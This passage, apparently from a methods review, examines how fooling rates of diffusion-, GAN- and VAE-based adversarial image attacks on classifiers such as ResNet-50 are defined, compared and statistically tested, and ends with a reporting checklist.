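Two attacks picked at random from the 20 share a combination only 28% of the time. On the classifier Inception-v3, for example, the published success rates are 100% for the ZO-ADMM attack and 92.2% for the Square attack. But ZO-ADMM's rate counts any misclassified image, however large the change, while Square's images also had to stay close to the originals. With no limit on the change, 100% is easy to reach, because an attacker could submit a photograph of something else.

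Even attacks tested under the same three conditions may not be comparable. Square and two other attacks each succeed at least 99% of the time within the same distance limit, but Square was tested on ResNet-50 and the other two on the smaller ResNet-34.

The three conditions leave out too much to describe attacks that generate images. SD-NAE requires a wrong class, runs for a fixed number of steps and sets no distance limit, so it shares the bottom row of the table with an attack that changes the pixels of photographs. A useful description of a generative attack would replace the distance limit with the check of the true class, and add the filter on starting images and the step rule.

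Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, find three recurring faults in tests of robustness to small pixel changes. Evaluators choose different models and metrics, allow unequal amounts of computation, and use implementations without checking them against the original code. Their optimality score compares an attack with the best result that any tested attack achieved at each size of change, so 100% means it matched the best throughout. On a set of small photographs, the standard attack APGD scored 90.9% with one software library and 26% with another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Researchers who rerun a rival method should therefore reproduce its published result before they report beating it.

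Recent papers on diffusion models have similar problems. Collins and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 study, both tested DiffAttack and ACA, two attacks that use a diffusion model to alter photographs. Both started from the same public dataset. These are the error rates on ResNet-50 for images that the attacker had prepared on another classifier, called the surrogate:

| Surrogate | DiffAttack | ACA |
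|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, in the study by Collins and colleagues | 29.0% | 50.9% |
| ViT-H, in the same study | 20.5% | 50.5% |
| average over other classifiers, in the study by Chen and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.5% |

ACA succeeds about twice as often as DiffAttack in one paper, but the two are nearly tied in the other. The choice of surrogates probably explains much of this difference, though the settings may also have differed. Someone who took DiffAttack's rate from one paper and ACA's from the other could make either attack look better.

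### SD-NAE and three alternatives

Lin and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running the alternative methods themselves, with the same classifier and definition of the fooling rate.

| Generator | What the optimisation changes | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | random latent | 10% |
| Stable Diffusion | encoding of the whole prompt | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion | vector of the class word | 43.5% |
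| BigGAN | random latent | 14% |

BigGAN is a generative adversarial network trained on ImageNet, and its row is their test of Song's 2018 method.

The 10% and 20% rates are evidence that SD-NAE's 43.5% isn't mostly chance, but only if the variants changed the pictures by similar amounts.

The step size gives a reason to doubt this. With SD-NAE's learning rate, 20 steps move each coordinate by at most about 0.02. That is about 2% of a typical latent coordinate, which is around 1 in size, but it could be as large as a word vector's coordinate, which is usually a few hundredths or less. Lin and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the rate for the other variables. If they didn't, the search over word vectors was much wider relative to the size of the coordinates. A fairer test would tune the learning rate separately for each variable, using starting images that don't appear in the final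 comparison.

Lin and colleagues tried several settings for BigGAN, the rival method, and reported the best result. This and their more lenient judging favour BigGAN, which makes the gap between 14% and 43.5% more convincing. Still, some BigGAN images barely changed during the optimisation and others turned into nonsense, so a method that adjusted the step size within each run might have done better.

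The BigGAN comparison also changes both the generator and the optimised variable. Only comparing the two latent rows isolates the effect of the generator, and if each used 200 runs, the difference between 10% and 14% could be due to chance.

We can't tell from the four rates what would happen under a last-step rule. A variant that changes the picture more may cause more classifier errors along the way and also ruin more pictures by step 20. If it also produces more misclassified images per run, the judges' mistakes will inflate its any-step rate more than the other variants' rates.

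### SD-MIAE's 79% against SD-NAE's 44%

Haque and colleagues extended SD-NAE by adding a pixel stage and called the result SD-MIAE. The pixel stage uses momentum, so each step follows the accumulated gradients of the earlier steps. Over 100 runs, SD-MIAE succeeded in 79%, compared with 44% for their own run of SD-NAE. They call this a 35% improvement, but it is an increase of 35 percentage points, or about 80% more successes.

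The 44% is close to Lin's 43.5%, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Only three of the ten classes were the same (forklift, fountain and hamster). Haque and colleagues also used 25 steps instead of 20 and set the generator to follow the prompt a little more strictly. With 100 runs, a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 54% could easily have produced 44%.

All of the additional 35 points come from the pixel stage, because the rate is 44% when the limit on pixel changes is zero. The comparison shows that adding a pixel attack to SD-NAE fools ResNet-50 more often, but not that SD-MIAE is better at steering the generator. Measuring the generator's contribution would have required running the same pixel attack on the untouched starting images. That baseline might be very high. When Collins and colleagues ran PGD, a standard pixel attack, against ResNet-50 on photographs, the classifier misclassified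 99.4% of them.

It is also hard to tell how large the pixel changes were. Haque and colleagues used a limit of 0.2, and their published algorithm keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. If the limit is on the same scale, each value could change by up to a fifth of the range, four times the limit of 0.05 that Mahmood and Rathbun use in one of their comparisons. But Haque and colleagues also tried limits up to 2.0, twice the full range, so they may have measured the limit on a different scale.

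SD-MIAE takes longer too, at about 37 seconds per image compared with 17 for SD-NAE. In that time, SD-NAE could make two attempts from each start. If a second attempt were just as likely to succeed and independent of the first, the rate would be

$$1-(1-0.44)^2=0.686,$$

or about 69%. Two attempts from the same start are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would probably be lower. Even so, a comparison with equal computing time could have a much smaller gap than 35 points.

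It is unclear when the method stops. Its diagram shows the process repeating until the classifier is wrong, but its algorithm runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the final image. This matters for SD-NAE because its images drifted further from the intended class with more steps. If Haque and colleagues judged only SD-NAE's final images, they may have missed better ones from earlier in the run.

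They checked the misclassified images by hand to see whether each still resembled its class, but they don't say who did this or how many images failed. Some of the gap may therefore come from SD-NAE images that fooled ResNet-50 and then failed the check.

The 4% error rate on starting images that were supposedly all correctly classified may describe unfiltered images from the ten classes, since Haque and colleagues also report that ResNet-50 was 96% accurate on those classes. Even if four of the 100 starting images were misclassified and counted as successes for both methods, the gap between the methods would hardly change, because SD-MIAE's rate over correctly classified starting images would also be slightly lower, at 78.1%.

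In the targeted test, SD-MIAE succeeded in 7% of runs and SD-NAE in 0%. If each method again had 100 runs, SD-NAE's zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.6%.

### How the ranking changes when only good images count

Maryam and colleagues compared variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models in a single framework. A VAE is an autoencoder that can also generate new images. They used five tasks: MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza.

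For each task, every generator made 100 starting images, and the researchers dropped those the classifier got wrong. A genetic search then changed the latent vectors. In each round it kept the vectors whose images came closest to fooling the classifier, combined them and added random changes. It stopped at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds. In total, 364 people judged the results, two per image.

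The table gives the results for the larger of two step sizes. The first number in each cell is how many images the classifier got wrong, and the second is how many of those were valid and still showed the intended class.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 36 | 96 → 42 | 87 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 8 | 83 → 15 | 95 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 4 | 69 → 5 | 87 → 37 |
| Teddy bear | 14 → 9 | 85 → 23 | 87 → 46 |
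| Pizza | 25 → 15 | 99 → 44 | 73 → 63 |

On house numbers, the diffusion model produced the most misclassified images and the fewest good ones. On pizza, the GAN produced the most misclassified images, but the diffusion model produced the most good ones. The label-only rate over correct starts was at least 97% for every generator on every task, so it can't distinguish between the generators.

With the smaller step size, the diffusion model produced 44 misclassified MNIST digits, compared with eight for the GAN and four for the VAE. But only six of the diffusion model's digits were good, compared with five of the GAN's and two of the VAE's, so it led the GAN by only one good image.

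The choice of denominator also affects which model ranks highest. For teddy bears, the VAE has the highest strict rate of the three, 64%, because nine of its 14 correct starts led to a good image, but the classifier had rejected the other 86 of its 100 starting images. A tester who wants as many good test images as possible would prefer the diffusion model, which produced 46 from 100 starting images. According to the paper's text, the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, a ratio of about 7.

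Both generators had the same number of rounds, but a round takes much longer with a diffusion model. Based on the published timings, the diffusion model took roughly 12 minutes of image generation per good pizza picture, while the GAN took about one minute. A tester who already has both generators could therefore get more good pictures from the GAN in a fixed amount of computing time.

Maryam and colleagues generated the diffusion model's starting images at a guidance scale of 3.5 but used 1.4 during the search. The guidance scale controls how closely the generator follows the prompt, and lowering it could turn a correctly classified image into a misclassified one even if the latent stayed the same. The start filter should have used images made at 1.4.

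### How precise a fooling rate is

SD-NAE's 43.5% comes from 87 successes in 200 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about

$$0.435\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.435\times0.565}{200}}=0.435\pm0.069,$$

or 37% to 50%. This allows for the luck of the draw in choosing the latents. It doesn't allow for mistakes by the judges or for a biased choice of classes.

The runs also come from only ten classes, with 20 runs in each. If strawberries are easy to turn into errors and gorillas are hard, 20 more runs on strawberries say little about how the method would do on an eleventh class. The within-class correlation, ρ, measures this. It is the share of the total variation in success that comes from differences between classes. With m runs per class, the variance of the fooling rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

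$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

For m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 200 runs then give about as much precision as 69 independent ones, and the interval widens by a factor of √2.9, from 6.9 to about 12 points either way. SD-NAE's true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 55%.

Lin and colleagues don't publish the successes for each class, so ρ is unknown. The next table shows what different values would mean.

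| ρ | Typical distance of a class's true rate from the average | Design effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1.0 | ± 7 points |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 1.95 | ± 10 points |
| 0.1 | 16 points | 2.9 | ± 12 points |
| 0.3 | 27 points | 6.7 | ± 18 points |

Even with a correlation of 0.1, class rates of 28% and 59% are both quite ordinary. Differences of this size wouldn't be surprising, given how much worse the digit 1 did than the other digits in Song's study.

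An evaluator who has the class counts can calculate the standard error from them without guessing ρ. Suppose the ten classes had 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13 and 16 successes out of 20, which also adds up to 87. The class rates then run from 15% to 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Dividing this by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of 6.3 points. With only ten classes, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the interval extends 14 points on either side of the mean, from 29% to 58%.

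The wider interval is meant for generalising to other classes. For predicting only how SD-NAE would do with new latents for the same ten classes, the differences between classes don't add uncertainty, and 37% to 50% is about right. The wider interval assumes that the ten classes are a random sample of the classes of interest. Lin and colleagues' final ten were not a random sample of ImageNet, so the interval can at best describe classes that would have passed the same selection.

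Adding classes narrows the interval more than adding runs per class. With ρ = 0.1, doubling the latents per class from 20 to 40 would double the computing time but narrow the interval only from ±11.7 to ±10.8 points. Spreading the original 200 runs over 40 classes, with five in each, would narrow it to ±8.1 points. But people would have to judge more classes, and some would be harder to recognise.

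Attacks that use random numbers add another source of uncertainty, because repeating the same attack on the same images can give a different result. Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of guiding the generator, which reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 13.9% and 14.2%. In another run with the same settings, the figures were 12.8% and 13.9%. The first method's result changed by 1.1 points between runs, more than the 0.3 points that separated the two methods in the first run. When methods are this close, the evaluator should repeat the whole experiment several times.

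### Paired tests

When two methods start from the same images, comparing them run by run is usually more precise than comparing two separate percentages. Some starting images are easy or hard to turn into errors whichever method is used, so runs from those images don't help show which method is better.

Let b be the number of starts on which only method A succeeds, and c the number on which only method B does. If the methods are equally good, b and c should be about the same, apart from chance. McNemar's test measures the difference by

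$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

If the methods are equally good, a value of z beyond 1.96 in either direction occurs about 5% of the time.

Lin and colleagues don't publish the outcome of each run, but their totals limit what a paired test could have found. Suppose all their Stable Diffusion variants used the same 200 starts. Changing the class word succeeded on 87 of them and changing the encoding of the whole prompt on 40, so b − c is 47. The sum b + c ranges from 47, if changing the class word also succeeded on all 40 of the other variant's successes, to 127, if the two variants never succeeded on the same start. So z is between 4.2 and 6.9, and the difference is too large to be chance even at the lower value.

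The difference between 10% and 20% for the other two variants is less certain, with z between 2.6 and 4.5. These calculations treat the starts as independent, but one variant's advantage may be large for some classes and absent for others. A design effect of 2.9 would divide every z by 1.7. The lowest z would then be 2.4 for the class word and 1.5 for the difference between 10% and 20%, and chance could easily produce a z of 1.5.

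With the outcomes of individual runs, the evaluator could deal with this by calculating the difference between the methods in each class and testing whether the ten differences average zero. The same test works for SD-NAE and BigGAN, which have classes in common but can't share starting images.

If Haque and colleagues' rates of 79% and 44% come from the same 100 starting images, z is between 4.0 and 5.9, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. But a significance test can't show whether the gap comes from better steering or from the added pixel attack.

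When b + c is small, an exact calculation is better than z. In the targeted test, SD-MIAE had seven successes and SD-NAE had none. If the methods were equally good, each of the seven successes would be equally likely to come from either method, and the probability of all seven coming from the same method would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 1.6%. So the difference is probably real, though both rates are very low.

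Pairing also reduces the number of runs needed. An evaluator needs about 1,550 independent runs for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 43.5% to 48.5%. If the methods share their starts and their results differ on 15% of them, about 460 starts are enough. At a minute per run, the computing time for each method falls from about 26 hours to under eight.

### What recent papers state

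The following five papers from 2025 and 2026 define success differently. They are examples from the literature discussed so far, so they don't show how common each practice is.

| Paper | Starting images | Image that counts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues, 2025 | noise; no start filter described | image from the last attempt | any misclassification; separate human study |
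| Dou and colleagues, 2025 | 1,179 generated images that ResNet-50 got right | image after 30 steps | any misclassification |
| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | pairs whose unattacked picture the model got right | the adversarial picture of the pair | misclassification; similarity to the unattacked picture reported separately |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 1,000 photographs, including some that the classifier got wrong | final image | lower accuracy of the classifier; image quality reported separately |
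| Song, Go and Jung, 2026 | photographs | any edited image that passes | misclassification and approval by a vision-language model |

The entry for Collins and colleagues doesn't show that their program can make several attempts at an image. If the classifier doesn't assign the target class, the program tries again with stronger guidance until it succeeds or runs out of attempts, so its success rate isn't comparable with one from a single attempt. Their main results also include a baseline error rate of 5.7% on untouched photographs, averaged over nine classifiers. Because their attack makes images from noise, the matching baseline would be the error rate on unattacked images from the same generator.

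Chen and colleagues measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set. A low FID suggests that the images look realistic as a group, but like other quality scores, it doesn't measure whether each image shows the intended class. If an attack turned some lions into tigers and an equal number of tigers into lions, the FID could stay almost the same.

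### What to report

A paper that gives a fooling rate for generated images should include:

- the classes, how the researchers chose them, and how many they dropped at each stage
- the filter for starting images, and the error rate of the same pipeline with the attack switched off
- the exact generator and classifier, including the settings and any resizing
- the number of steps, restarts and queries, the computing time per run, and how the researchers tuned each method
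- the step rule, preferably with a curve of success against steps and a matching curve for control runs
- who judged the images, what they knew, how they voted, and how often they were wrong on images of known class
- for an automatic checker, its agreement with people on misclassified images from the same experiment
- the number of runs and successes in each class, with an interval that allows for differences between classes
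- a file with the outcome of every run and an identifier for its starting image, so that others can do paired tests
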